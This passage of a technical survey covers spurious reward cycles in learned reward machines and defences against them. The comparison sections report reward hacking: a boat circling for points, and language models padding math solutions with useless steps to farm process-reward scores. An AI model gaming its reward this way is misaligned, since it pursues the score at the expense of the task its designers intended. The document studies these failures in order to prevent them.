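| R-max with the correct automaton | optimal after about 2 million steps | optimal after about 1 million steps |
| R-max with EDSM | close to optimal after about 8 million steps | improves gradually towards the optimum |
| Q-learning with the correct automaton | worse than R-max | optimal after about 3 million steps |
| Q-learning with EDSM | slightly better than with the correct automaton | optimal after about 3 million steps |

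The Q-learning result on the task with every fruit shows that an agent's score doesn't reliably indicate whether its automaton is correct. The automata from EDSM partly encoded where objects lay on the grid, which helped the agent on that map.

L* had trouble with both tasks. The robot often fails to carry out a requested sequence because its moves don't always go as intended. After a fixed number of failed attempts, the program records the sequence as unrewarded, which can give L* false evidence. On a third task, which rewards picking up a fruit after two moves to the right, L* reached the optimum after about 10 million steps, while EDSM leveled off below it.

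EDSM did well on the first-fruit task, but its automata may still have contained spurious cycles. An automaton that wrongly predicted a reward for the second fruit would send the robot to pick it up. But the robot already has a reason to do so, because the trial ends early only when both stains are clean and both fruits are in the basket, and most steps until then carry a penalty of 1. A correct and an incorrect automaton could therefore lead to much the same behaviour. Because of the delay, the correct automaton for this task also has to count three steps, so the two tasks differ in more than whether the reward repeats.

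### Machines learned from demonstrations

An agent trained on a frozen machine gets all its reward from that machine, so there is no other reward to compare it with. If the agent repeats the coffee loop, its training score rises and it appears to be doing well. The most similar setup is in work on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's behaviour.

In *Reward Learning using Structural Motifs in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Saqur, Garg and Rudzicz (2022) first learn the structure of the machine from demonstrations and then its rewards. To find the structure, they search for a machine of limited size whose states predict the next events as well as possible, rather than merging states. Two stages can therefore end up as one state if similar events follow them, even if their rewards differ.

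The second step provides some protection against loops. The program repeatedly trains an agent on the current rewards and compares how often the agent and the expert visit each pair of machine state and observation. If the agent visits a pair more often than the expert does, the program lowers the reward there. For example, if the agent delivers five coffees and the expert delivers one, the reward for delivery falls. But if the first and later deliveries share a machine state, lowering the reward for the later ones also lowers it for the first. The comparison also ends once the rewards are final, so it can't correct an agent that later uses them in a different environment.

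Saqur and colleagues tested the method on coffee delivery, mail delivery, delivery of both, and a patrol of four locations. It learned all four tasks, while two standard methods without a machine failed on each. During training, the environment did not reset when the agent reached the goal, because a reset would have revealed the true reward. The agent could therefore continue past the goal, where a spurious cycle could matter. But the training curves show only the reward the agent would have earned in the true task, so a high score could occur whether or not the learned machine also rewarded repetition.

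The learned machines were not always correct. For the task of delivering both coffee and mail, Saqur and colleagues show the learned machine with its rewards, and it has six states instead of four. One of its transitions came from location D, which is irrelevant to the task but which the expert happened to cross on the way to the coffee. The method also failed on the hardest of four tasks for a simulated robot arm, whose correct machine has seven states. Saqur and colleagues suspect that the agent had learned a wrong reward structure, but they do not say whether it contained a loop.

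Shehab and colleagues can rule out more because they prove that, given exact knowledge of how the expert acts, the learned machine and the true one lead to the same optimal behaviour in the expert's environment. If the expert does not keep delivering coffee, the learned machine therefore cannot make endless delivery the best plan there. It may still contain a cycle that the agent cannot complete or has no reason to use, and a new environment could make that cycle worth using.

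### Machines written by language models

Some recent systems use a language model to write the machine from a description of the task. These systems don't merge states, so a spurious cycle would have to come from misinterpreting the task. But an agent that receives its reward from such a machine could still exploit the cycle, just as an agent trained on an inferred machine could.

*RM-VLM*, published in November 2026, can train an agent entirely on a machine's rewards. A second model identifies which events have happened from the images in stored episodes, and the machine turns those events into rewards. The episodes contain images and actions but no rewards from the environment, so no trace can become a counterexample.

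Two of the tasks differ only in whether the reward should repeat. In one, the agent has to visit a red, a green and a blue triangle in order. In the other, it has to do so repeatedly. Traces that end after the first blue triangle would look the same for both tasks, but only the second task's description includes the word "repeatedly". In ten attempts at each of twelve tasks, the language model wrote 114 machines that gave the same rewards as the expert-written reference for every sequence of events. The other six were malformed, so none of the valid machines had a spurious reward cycle.

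The experiments that trained agents used the expert-written machines, so they do not test how an agent responds to a mistake in a generated one. On the repeating task, the agents completed as many cycles as agents trained with perfect information about events. This shows that agents can learn to exploit a reward cycle when the task really contains one. The researchers also tested the agents in the environment during training and kept the version that did best. This could reject an agent that was repeating a spurious loop, but it would not correct the machine.

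Another approach adds the machine's rewards to those of the environment. *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to write machines that reward intermediate steps, such as picking up a key or opening a door. In a Minecraft-like world, the environment gives a reward only for finding a diamond. The machine also rewards progress in gathering wood, stone and iron. With these added rewards, the agent completes the whole sequence, while the same learning algorithm without the machine makes almost no progress.

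JIRP's comparison would not work here because the machine is supposed to give rewards that the environment does not, so a difference between the two does not indicate a mistake. If the machine rewarded a step repeatedly, the environment's reward would not correct it, and the agent would keep repeating the loop whenever that gave more reward than finishing the task. Creus Castanver and colleagues state that well-designed machines preserve the optimal behaviour of the original task, but a machine with such a spurious cycle would not. They had a language model judge the correctness of machines for 1,000 tasks, and larger models generated correct machines more often. People can also review the machines, but the method does not require it.

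A language model can also help without fully determining the reward. In *Using Large Language Models to Automate and Expedite Reinforcement Learning*, Meshkat Alsadat, Gaglione and colleagues (2024) ask a language model for an automaton that describes which event sequences could end in a reward. Their program then searches for a smallest reward machine that fits the stored counterexamples and gives positive rewards only where this automaton allows them. In the coffee task, an automaton that allows a reward only for the first delivery would rule out the machine with the coffee-and-office loop before the agent tries it.

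The environment can still correct both the machine and the automaton. If the agent earns a reward for a sequence that the automaton excludes, the program adds the sequence to the prompt and requests a new automaton. After a limited number of requests, the program can continue without an automaton. In two case studies, the method reached optimal behaviour 30% faster. An automaton that mistakenly allows a second delivery does not prevent the loop, but the agent's first unrewarded attempt still produces a counterexample.

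### No direct measurement of reward cycles

No published experiment appears to measure how often state merging creates reward cycles or how often agents exploit them. A direct test would compare agents trained on a machine with a spurious cycle to agents trained on the same machine without it, and none of the studies of JIRP, EDSM or frozen machines does this.

*When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) examines a related problem in an environment that contains a hidden automaton. The agent receives a reward of 1 at the end of an episode if the automaton is in an accepting state. The researchers know the automaton exactly, so they can measure whether the agent has learned to track the automaton's state or relies on a shortcut that merely correlates with reward. But the agent does not use an inferred machine, and it cannot benefit from a reward cycle because it receives at most one reward per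 episode.

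## Comparison with looping exploits of hand-written rewards

Although nobody seems to have measured how often agents exploit loops created by merging, researchers have seen agents exploit loops in hand-written rewards. The best-known cases involve reward shaping, which adds bonuses to a task's reward to guide the agent towards its goal. Faulty bonuses have a well-understood remedy, but it only partly works for a wrongly merged machine.

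### A bicycle, a soccer robot and a boat

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In a passage quoted by Klassen (2016) in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, they explain that they first rewarded the agent for progress towards the goal but did not penalise it for moving away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Half of a circle with a 50-metre radius brings the bicycle about 100 metres closer to a distant goal, and the agent kept the reward for that progress even though the other half of the circle reversed it.

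Klassen reduces the problem to four positions in a row, followed by a goal. The final step into the goal pays 100, and every other step costs 1. Suppose a designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step towards the goal except the final one. A step forward now pays 2 and a step back costs 1, so the agent gains 1 every two steps by going back and forth. Without discounting, these gains eventually exceed any reward at the goal. By hand calculation, the goal is the better choice only if γ is below about 0.995.

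Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a similar problem with a robot meant to score goals in soccer. If the designer adds a reward for getting the ball, the robot may earn more by touching it repeatedly than by scoring. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traces well-known "bugs" of this kind to bonuses that lack a particular mathematical form.

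OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players earn points by hitting targets along the route, and OpenAI had assumed the score would reflect how well the agent raced. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored 20% more on average than human players.

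DeepMind (2020) calls the points for targets a shaping reward. But according to OpenAI, the game does not directly reward progress around the course. The agent therefore needs a reward for finishing the race as well as a corrected shaping reward.

### Language models that repeat steps

A more recent case comes from training language models to solve math problems. A process reward model is a second model that scores each step of a solution for correctness. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, added these scores to a reward for a correct final answer. The language model learned to write many short steps that did not help solve the problem, some of them a single word or an emoji.

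In one example, the first five steps scored between 0.93 and 0.98. Later steps such as "ready" and "nothing" scored only 0.12 and 0.13 but still added to the total, which reached 146.42. In Gao and colleagues' main experiments, a correct answer had a weight of 5 and step scores a weight of 1. Six needless steps scoring 0.9 each would therefore earn more than solving the problem, if we ignore the penalty for drifting from the original model.

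Gao and colleagues also scored solutions they had altered. Solutions with a repeated middle step or nonsense added at the end received far more reward than the originals. A fixed penalty per step did not reliably prevent this, just as it does not stop a coffee loop whose reward exceeds its penalties.

They then tried two corrections. "Clip" subtracts a threshold from every score and sets any positive result to zero, so an extra step can never add reward. "Delta" subtracts the next step's score from the current one. Nearly all the scores then cancel when the rewards are added up, so the total depends only on the first step's score and the final answer.

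The table shows how a model with 1.5 billion parameters performed on MATH, a set of difficult mathematical problems.

| Reward in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No further training | 24.90% |
| Correct answers only | 30.58% |
| Correct answers and step scores | 11.16% |
| With Clip | 30.30% |
| With Delta | 30.68% |
| With Clip and Delta | 31.44% |

The 11.16% comes from the first of five passes through the training questions, and the model got much worse in later passes. The loop therefore did great harm, while the corrected step scores improved the result by less than one percentage point over training on correct answers alone.

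Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) found in *Stop Summation* that summing step scores can also make training collapse almost immediately. Their models learned to write only preliminary thinking, which scored well, and never solved the problem. They replaced the sum with the lowest score among the remaining steps, which adding a step cannot raise. This matched the performance of training on correct answers with about 30% as many training steps.

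A separate collapse occurred in their experiments when the automatic checker accepted the final answers of some long, highly repetitive solutions. Training on these solutions ruined the model within five updates. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites other studies in which models add correct but unnecessary steps without becoming more accurate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists exploitable step scores as a weakness of process rewards.

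### Similar loops with different causes

In all these cases, the agent can repeat behavior that earns a positive total reward, and repeating it is worth more than finishing. The same formula gives the value of a lap of the lagoon and of a loop between coffee and office. The environment must also allow the repetition. The boat needed targets that reappeared, and the coffee loop may need somebody to refill the coffee machine. A language model can keep collecting similar scores until it reaches the length limit, although it never returns to exactly the same state because its text gets longer with every step.

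The loops arise differently. Randløv and Alstrøm chose to reward progress and not to punish the opposite, so anyone who works through one lap with their rule can find the loop. In the coffee task, the records did not cover what happens after the first delivery, and RPNI filled the gap by sending the machine back to the start. A second delivery therefore earns a reward, though nobody decided that it should.

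A designer can also test a hand-written rule against recorded episodes. The mistake is obvious if an episode shows the bicycle riding in circles and collecting a high reward. The merged coffee machine passes the same test because it correctly predicts the reward in every recorded trace. Its diagram shows a rewarded cycle, but nobody can tell from the records alone whether the task itself has one.

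More experience can also correct a loop created by state merging, but it doesn't fix a hand-written reward. The boat received points on every lap, so further episodes only reinforced circling, and the bicycle's reward stays wrong until someone rewrites it. If the environment still gives the true rewards, an agent that tries to exploit the coffee loop soon produces a counterexample to the learned machine. With enough of the right traces, RPNI can then infer the correct one.

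OpenAI suggests learning from demonstrations, since most people would try to finish the race. Copying their behaviour avoids the lagoon without requiring a reward. But an algorithm that infers a reward machine from demonstrations may still create a loop, because demonstrations rarely include an unrewarded second delivery. OpenAI also considers inferring a reward from many similar games and warns that such a reward could extrapolate wrongly to a new game, which is closer to what happens in a wrong merge.

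The language-model case has features of both, because its step scores come from a learned model but people decided to add them up. Gao and colleagues labelled a step as correct if at least one of eight attempts to continue from it reached the right answer. Repeating a correct step will often leave the right answer within reach, so the repetition can also count as correct. More data labelled this way would therefore probably not remove the loop.

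### Why potential-based bonuses cannot favour a loop

The mathematical form identified by Ng and colleagues is potential-based shaping. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. For a step from s to s′, the agent receives the bonus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

In the bicycle example, with γ = 1, the potential could rise as the bicycle gets closer to the goal. Riding away would then lose exactly as much reward as riding back gains.

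Suppose an agent takes k steps through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₖ. The bonus for step i + 1 has a discount of γⁱ, so the bonuses add up to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)) + … + (γᵏΦ(sₖ) − γᵏ⁻¹Φ(sₖ₋₁)).

Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only the first and last remain:

γᵏΦ(sₖ) − Φ(s₀).

If the path is a loop, sₖ is the same state as s₀, and one round gives

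(γᵏ − 1)Φ(s₀).

Without discounting (γ = 1), the bonuses cancel out over a loop. In Klassen's example, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 give a bonus of 3 for each step forward and a penalty of 3 for each step back. Going forward one step and back again then gives a total reward of −2, which is the ordinary penalty for two steps.

With discounting, the bonuses for one round can still be positive if Φ(s₀) is negative. But repeating the loop for ever gives

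(γᵏ − 1)Φ(s₀) / (1 − γᵏ) = −Φ(s₀).

This total does not depend on the loop. An agent that finishes the task also receives −Φ(s₀) in bonuses if the final state has a potential of 0. The bonuses therefore add the same amount to the return of every behaviour from the same starting state, and do not change which behaviour is best. Ng and colleagues also prove that any other kind of bonus can lead to worse behaviour unless the designer knows more about the environment.

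In Toro Icarte and colleagues' version of the coffee machine, delivering the coffee or breaking a decoration ends the episode. They set each machine state's potential to the negative of its value. At γ = 0.9, the potentials are −0.9 before the coffee, −1 after it and 0 at the end. The agent receives a bonus of 0.09 for each step it waits without coffee, so waiting is a reward cycle.

Yet waiting forever earns 0.09/(1 − 0.9) = 0.9 in discounted bonuses, and breaking a decoration straight away also earns 0.9. If the agent fetches the coffee in one step and delivers it in the next, the bonuses are 0 and 1, which also total 0.9 after discounting. Only the task's own reward for the delivery makes one of these behaviours better than the others.

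### Adding potential-based bonuses to a merged machine

A merged machine can supply bonuses while the environment still gives the true rewards. The hand calculation below uses the two-state machine inferred from (c, o; 0, 1) and (o; 0), with γ = 0.99 and one step per event. The machine predicts a reward of 1 for every round of coffee and office, but the environment rewards only the first delivery. The table compares two ways of turning these predictions into bonuses. One adds each predicted reward directly, and the other uses the potentials of Toro Icarte and colleagues.

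| Behaviour | True reward | Predicted rewards as bonuses | Potential-based bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 49.75 |
| Deliver once, then do nothing | 0.99 | 0.99 | 49.75 |
| Deliver for ever | 0.99 | 49.75 | 49.75 |

If the agent receives the predicted rewards as bonuses, its best strategy is to keep delivering coffee forever. Potential-based bonuses remove this incentive even though the machine is wrong. Each delivery still earns a bonus of 1, but an agent that does nothing receives about 0.50 at every step and ends up with the same total. The agent gains 0.99 from the first delivery and nothing from any later one.

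The wrong machine can still slow learning. The bonuses add up to about 50 times the true reward, so small errors in the agent's estimates could hide the benefit of delivering the first coffee. Toro Icarte and colleagues found that, even with correct machines, such bonuses helped Q-learning in grid worlds but not in tasks with continuous movement.

Potential-based shaping cannot help if the merged machine itself provides the task's reward, because shaping preserves the best behaviour under that reward. In the coffee-and-mail task with R = 5, giving the starting state a potential of 10 lowers the value of every plan by 10, so endless coffee delivery is still the best plan.

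A suitable potential can even hide the loop. In the two-state machine, suppose the potential of each state equals its value instead of the negative of its value. With the bonuses included, fetching coffee and delivering it both give a reward of 0, so the cycle no longer has a positive total reward. But doing nothing now gives a reward of about −0.50 per step, or −49.75 in the long run, so the agent still prefers to deliver coffee for ever, by exactly the same margin of 49.75 as before.

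The corrections for language models do not solve this problem either. Under Delta, both the correct sequence (c, o) and ten rounds of it would earn 0, because the reward for the first event is 0. Taking the lowest reward would also give 0 for a correct delivery, since fetching the coffee earns no reward. Gao and colleagues could limit the step scores and still reward the task's goal because they had a separate reward for correct answers. An agent trained only on a frozen merged machine has no separate reward, so someone has to correct the machine itself, either with further traces or with constraints on its structure.

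## Preventing and detecting spurious reward cycles

A designer who knows that a task gives its reward only once can restrict inference to machines that cannot give the reward twice, so the algorithm does not have to learn this from traces. A designer without this knowledge can make the algorithm merge more cautiously, collect the missing traces, or search the finished machine for reward cycles. The coffee examples below again use invented traces and hand calculation.

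### Machines that cannot pay twice

Xu and colleagues describe a subclass of reward machines that suits tasks with rare rewards. The designer marks some states as final. The machine outputs a reward of 1 whenever it enters a final state from another state, and 0 on every other transition. No final state may lie on a cycle, except for a self-loop.

Reward cycles cannot occur in reward machines that give rewards only on entering a final state from a different state and that never return to a final state after leaving it. A reward cycle would need at least one rewarded transition into a final state, and completing the cycle would mean leaving that state and returning to it. An episode can therefore collect at most one reward per final state. Xu and colleagues mention this subclass as a useful special case, but JIRP itself searches all reward machines.

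Every two-state machine that fits the traces (c, o; 0, 1) and (o; 0) has a reward cycle, so the smallest machine in the subclass has three states: "no coffee", "has coffee" and a final state, which the agent reaches by delivering the coffee. Both events must keep the machine in the final state, because the other two states lead back to it and leaving would create a reward cycle. The machine therefore models everything after the reward correctly, although no trace continues that far.

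Two transitions remain open. An office visit from "no coffee" can lead to "no coffee" or "has coffee", and a second coffee pickup from "has coffee" can lead to any of the three states. Only one of the six possible machines is correct. The others contain one or two of these errors:

- If the unrewarded office visit leads to "has coffee", two office visits earn 1 without any coffee.
- If the second coffee pickup leads back to "no coffee", the sequence (c, c, o) earns nothing.
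- If the second coffee pickup leads to the final state, two pickups earn 1 without a delivery.

RPNI could apply the restriction by undoing any merge that puts a rewarded transition on a cycle. On these two traces, it would merge o into the root, as before, but would not merge co with either the root or c. The result is the correct machine if missing transitions leave the state unchanged and give a reward of 0. From the single trace (c, o; 0, 1), however, RPNI would still merge c into the root. The resulting machine would give a reward of 1 only once per episode, at the first office visit, but would do so with or without coffee.

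Restricting the machines to this subclass also makes some tasks impossible to represent. If people keep requesting coffee and every delivery earns a reward, the correct machine has a reward cycle. A machine in the subclass needs another final state for every delivery in the longest trace, so the algorithm must infer a larger machine whenever an episode has more deliveries than any before it.

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues use a stricter rule. Each automaton has one accepting state, for success, and one rejecting state, for failure that the agent cannot undo. Both are absorbing, so no event leads out of them. This works well when only completing the task earns a reward. In the coffee-and-mail task, the agent also earns a reward for the coffee on the way, so an absorbing state after the mail delivery would leave the coffee loop in place. Absorbing states also don't prevent shortcuts. One automaton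 ignored the coffee because the agent had always passed it on the way to the office, and that automaton had an absorbing accepting state too.

### Forbidding all cycles

In most of their office experiments, Furelos-Blanco and colleagues forbade all cycles between different states. Self-loops remain, because an event that matches no outgoing edge leaves the state unchanged. These self-loops never give reward, but a reward machine with rewards on its transitions would need a separate ban on rewarded self-loops.

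They measured how this restriction affects learning, using 50 randomly generated office grids and 20 runs per task. The table shows the average number of traces the learner needed for its final automaton and its total running time.

| Task | Traces, no cycles | Traces, cycles allowed | Time, no cycles | Time, cycles allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver coffee | 8.7 | 9.6 | 0.4 s | 0.5 s |
| Deliver coffee and mail | 29.0 | 33.8 | 18.9 s | 774.7 s |
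| Visit A, B, C and D in order | 54.9 | 81.0 | 163.2 s | 1,961.7 s |

None of these tasks needs a cycle. When the learner is allowed to use cycles, it has more automata to search and needs extra traces to rule out the wrong cyclic ones. The twelvefold slowdown on the last task is imprecise because the standard error of the slower time is 1,123.8 seconds. The rise from 54.9 to 81.0 traces is much clearer.

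This is the closest published measurement of how much evidence it takes to exclude unwanted cycles. But the accepting state is absorbing, so the cycles run between intermediate states that give no reward. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how often a learner would create a reward cycle.

Banning cycles makes learning harder in two further tasks, where the agent drops its coffee when it steps on a decoration and has to fetch another. The correct automaton returns from "has coffee" to "no coffee", which is a harmless cycle. Without cycles, the automaton needs new states for each time the agent drops the coffee and picks it up again, so its size depends on the largest number of drops in any recorded episode. With cycles banned, the learner found an automaton in only 10 of 20 runs when the agent had to deliver coffee, and in 2 of 20 when it had to deliver coffee and mail. With cycles allowed,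 learning the coffee automaton took 0.6 seconds and about 10 traces.

The final-state rule would have permitted the cycle that these tasks need, because none of the transitions in that cycle are rewarded. A ban on all cycles is therefore stricter than necessary for a designer who only wants to prevent repeated rewards.

Later work by some of the same researchers keeps the absorbing states. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, infer reward machines when sensors sometimes report the wrong events. In their definition of the learning task, no edge may leave the accepting or rejecting state, but edges may connect any two other states in both directions, so cycles are allowed. One step of the method suits acyclic machines better because it lists all paths from the initial state to the accepting and rejecting states. In a machine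 with a cycle, this list is finite only if paths are not allowed to repeat a state.

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues also compress their traces to speed up learning. They delete steps without events, then treat consecutive repeats of the same event as one. Learning the coffee-and-mail automaton took 18.9 seconds with compression and more than two and a half hours without it.

Compression, which makes the machine ignore consecutive repeats of an event, would also disable some reward cycles. One of the wrong coffee machines gives a reward for every office visit once the agent has coffee. With compression, the agent would earn nothing for leaving the office and coming straight back. It could still collect the reward again if another event that doesn't change the machine's state happened in between, and the loop of coffee and office would be unaffected. The drawback is that the machine could no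 longer count repetitions, which it needs to do when a task requires pulling a lever four times in a row.

### Requiring evidence for a merge

A more general safeguard is to refuse merges that the data do not positively support. Hammerschmidt, State and Verwer recovered a correct machine by excluding merges with very low scores. On the coffee traces (c, o; 0, 1) and (o; 0), suppose a merge needs at least one pair of recorded rewards that agree. No merge meets this requirement, so the machine remains the prefix tree with four states. This removes the loop but also prevents the correct merge of o into the root, so the machine can no longer predict anything about an agent that visits the office before fetching coffee.

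With more data, the loop can return despite the threshold. If the first trace is instead (c, o, o; 0, 1, 0), the agent visits the office again after the delivery. "Already paid" and "no coffee" then both have a recorded office visit that earned 0. This counts as one agreement, so the algorithm merges the two states, and every round of coffee and office earns a reward.

Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem. Each further office visit without new coffee adds another agreement, so a long enough episode of this kind can satisfy any threshold. All these agreements concern the same event, which earns 0 in both stages. A single recorded example of (c, o) after the delivery would be more informative than any number of these visits, but a minimum score only requires a certain amount of evidence and doesn't check whether it includes that sequence.

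Rules about the order of events can supply what the traces lack. Hasanbeig, Jeppu and colleagues, in *Symbolic Task Inference in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, mention versions of EDSM that use such rules to avoid over-generalising, and point out that somebody must know the rules in advance. For the coffee task, two rules would be enough:

- No reward comes before the first coffee pickup.
- No episode contains more than one reward.

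Suppose RPNI undoes every merge that would allow a sequence to break a rule. From the single trace (c, o; 0, 1), the first rule prevents it from merging c into the root, and the second prevents it from merging co into either of the earlier states. If missing transitions again leave the state unchanged, the result is the correct machine. With only the first rule, the machine would reward every round of coffee and office, and with only the second, it would reward an office visit without coffee.

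But a person who can state both rules has already described most of the task. Ordering rules are more useful when the person knows only part of the task, for example that a reward never repeats, and the rest can be learned from the traces.

### DeepSynth's check on short sequences

*DeepSynth* avoids state merging and looks for the smallest automaton with a solver. The solver has the same difficulty as a merging algorithm, because an automaton with one state accepts every trace. The method therefore adds a check that comes from Jeppu, Melham and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Concise Models from Long Execution Traces*. It works like this:

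1. Move a window of three events along the traces and keep each distinct segment once.
2. Search for an automaton with one state that contains all these segments. If there is none, try two states, then three, and so on.
3. List every sequence of l events that the automaton allows. If one of them never occurs in the traces, forbid it and search again.
4. Check that the automaton accepts the complete traces. If it does not, add the missing part and search again.

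The length l controls how far the automaton may generalise. Both Jeppu and colleagues and Hasanbeig and colleagues use l = 2.

A similar check would catch the coffee loop, at least at first. In the traces (c, o; 0, 1) and (o; 0), the only consecutive pair of events is coffee then office. The merged two-state machine also allows office then coffee, and office then office. Since neither pair occurs in the traces, the check rejects the machine.

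One harmless episode can defeat this check. Suppose the agent visits the office twice without coffee and then fetches some, which gives the trace (o, o, c; 0, 0, 0). This trace supplies both missing pairs. RPNI still returns the same two-state machine, which now passes, although no episode contains a second delivery or even a coffee pickup after the first delivery. The machine passes because the check compares neighbouring events without regard to the stage in which they occurred.

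With l = 3, the check would reject the machine again, because no trace contains coffee, office and coffee in a row. But longer sequences also make it harder for the correct machine to pass. It allows every sequence of the two events, so the traces must contain all 8 sequences of length 3, or all 32 of length 5. *DeepSynth* adds that a larger l increases the running time. Jeppu and colleagues chose l = 2 as a compromise that keeps the solver's problem manageable without making the automaton too general.

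The method has produced smaller automata than state merging. DeepSynth's automaton had 6 states for the crafting task on which the merging tool MINT needed 49, and 5 states for another crafting task on which MINT needed 14. From a record of 259 events from an emulated USB interface, Jeppu and colleagues obtained a model with 7 states, while the smallest model from state merging had 91. None of these automata outputs rewards, so the comparisons are not direct evidence about reward cycles.

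The solver is slower than merging. Processing each distinct segment only once cut the running time for one record of 2,076 events from about six and a half hours to one minute.

DeepSynth also limits what an agent can gain from a cycle. In the version by Hasanbeig and colleagues, the agent receives the task's own reward from the environment, plus a small bonus the first time it reaches each automaton state in an episode. In the two-state coffee machine, ten rounds of coffee and office would therefore earn only one bonus, for reaching "has coffee". The agent learned to fetch a key and open a door in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* when it received these bonuses, but it never got the key without them.

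A frozen reward machine could also reward each transition only once per episode. This would cap the total reward, whatever mistakes the merging algorithm had made. However, tasks that should reward repetition would no longer work. The agent would also have to remember which transitions had already given a reward, because the pair of environment state and machine state does not contain this information.

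### Collecting the missing traces

All the safeguards so far are meant to compensate for missing evidence. If the agent can still act in the environment, collecting that evidence is often better. The simplest change is to let episodes continue after the goal, so that the records can include a second delivery that earns no reward. The designer then has to decide what the environment does after the task is complete, and the agent spends time on steps that cannot improve its performance.

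Varying the environment helps prevent shortcuts. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues trained on sets of random grids partly because a single grid can make a necessary step look unnecessary. In their first set, coffee and office never shared a square in the first 10 grids but did in some of the first 50, so the learner needed the larger number of grids to learn that both events may happen at once. More grids don't help prevent the loop, however, if every episode ends at the goal.

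Because a trained agent mostly repeats near-optimal paths, Parac and colleagues add two kinds of artificial examples. The first kind consists of the beginnings of successful and failed traces, which serve as examples of unfinished episodes. For the second kind, the program takes each path through the current machine to the accepting or rejecting state, removes some of its steps, and labels the resulting trace by the state in which the machine ends.

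Neither kind would correct the coffee machine. The only proper beginning of (c, o) is (c), which shows that coffee alone is not enough but not whether it is necessary. Leaving out the coffee gives (o), which would test this, but the label comes from the current machine, so a machine with the shortcut would label it a success. Parac and colleagues use these examples to keep a noisy learner from forgetting rare behaviour, and copying the current machine makes sense for that purpose.

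A more targeted method is to test each suspected loop:

1. Find a shortest event sequence from the initial state to the loop.
2. Carry it out and then go round the loop twice.
3. Compare the rewards with the machine's predictions.

Two rounds of the loop are a sensible minimum for a test because the first may repeat a recorded episode. In the coffee and office loop, the second round earns 0 instead of the predicted 1 and produces a counterexample. Unlike relearning from failed attempts, a deliberate test doesn't require training the agent to exploit the loop first.

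Two rounds aren't always enough. If the agent earned a reward for only the first three deliveries to the office, the test would wrongly confirm that the loop earns rewards forever. If the correct machine has at most n states, n rounds are enough. After n rounds, the machine must be in a state in which an earlier round started, so every later round repeats one that the agent has already tried. If all n rounds earned the predicted rewards, the loop will keep earning them. For the three-state coffee task, three rounds would therefore be enough.

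A suspected loop can be judged only if the agent completes the sequence, which Gaon and Brafman's robot often could not do. An incomplete attempt neither confirms nor rules out the loop.

### Asking before merging

In query-driven state merging, which Pierre Dupont and colleagues described in 2008, a person who knows the task answers questions while the algorithm runs. Before accepting a merge, the algorithm shows the person event sequences that the merge would newly allow, and the person says whether the machine would handle them correctly. If not, the algorithm undoes the merge and stores the answer as a new trace.

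The table shows how this could work for a reward machine, starting with the traces (c, o; 0, 1) and (o; 0). RPNI has already found that c conflicts with the root.

| Proposed merge | Sequence in the question | Predicted last reward | True last reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o into root | o, c, o | 1 | 1 | keep |
| co into root | c, o, c, o | 1 | 0 | undo |
| co into c | c, o, o | 1 | 0 | undo; co turns red |
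| coc into root | c, o, c, c, o | 1 | 0 | undo |
| coc into co | c, o, c, c, c, o | 0 | 0 | keep |
| coo into root | c, o, o, c, o | 1 | 0 | undo |
| coo into c | c, o, o, o | 1 | 0 | undo |
| coo into co | c, o, o, o, o | 0 | 0 | keep |

After eight questions, the machine has the three correct states. The five sequences that led to a merge being undone are the same five that the agent had to discover by failing in the relearning example. None of the questions covered a second coffee pickup before the delivery, because no trace contains one and so no merge involves it. The machine handles this case correctly only if missing transitions leave the state unchanged.

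The person may miss a spurious loop if the algorithm asks the wrong question. For the merge of co into the root, the algorithm could have asked about (c, o, o) instead. The merged machine correctly predicts rewards of 0, 1 and 0 for that sequence, so the person would have approved the loop. Asking several questions per merge reduces this risk but demands more of the person, who must work out the rewards for sequences that get longer as the machine grows.

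### Searching the finished machine

A finished machine is small enough to search directly for reward cycles by finding its strongly connected components. Two states belong to the same component if each can be reached from the other. A state that has no such two-way connection with another state forms its own component.

If no reward is negative, the machine has a reward cycle exactly when a transition with a positive reward starts and ends in the same strongly connected component.

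- Suppose a paid transition leads from u to v, and both are in the same component. Then some path leads from v back to u. Together they form a cycle, and since nothing on the path back costs anything, the total is positive.
- Suppose there is a reward cycle. At least one of its transitions has a positive reward. The cycle leads from the end of this transition back to its start, so both are in the same component.

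Standard algorithms find the components in time proportional to the number of states and transitions. The program can ignore any states that the machine cannot reach from its initial state. Applied to the coffee machines, the search gives these results:

| Machine | Components | Rewarded office visit | Reward cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| From (c, o; 0, 1) | the single state | self-loop | yes |
| From that trace and (o; 0) | "no coffee" and "has coffee" together | from "has coffee" to "no coffee" | yes |
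| From both and (c, o, c, o; 0, 1, 0, 0) | "no coffee" and "has coffee" together | self-loop on "has coffee" | yes |
| Correct machine | each of the three states on its own | from "has coffee" to "already paid" | no |

In the machine built from two traces, the shortest path from "no coffee" back to "has coffee" is a coffee pickup. Combining this pickup with the rewarded office visit gives a cycle of coffee, then office. The search requires no episodes or agent, so it also works on a frozen machine whose training environment no longer exists.

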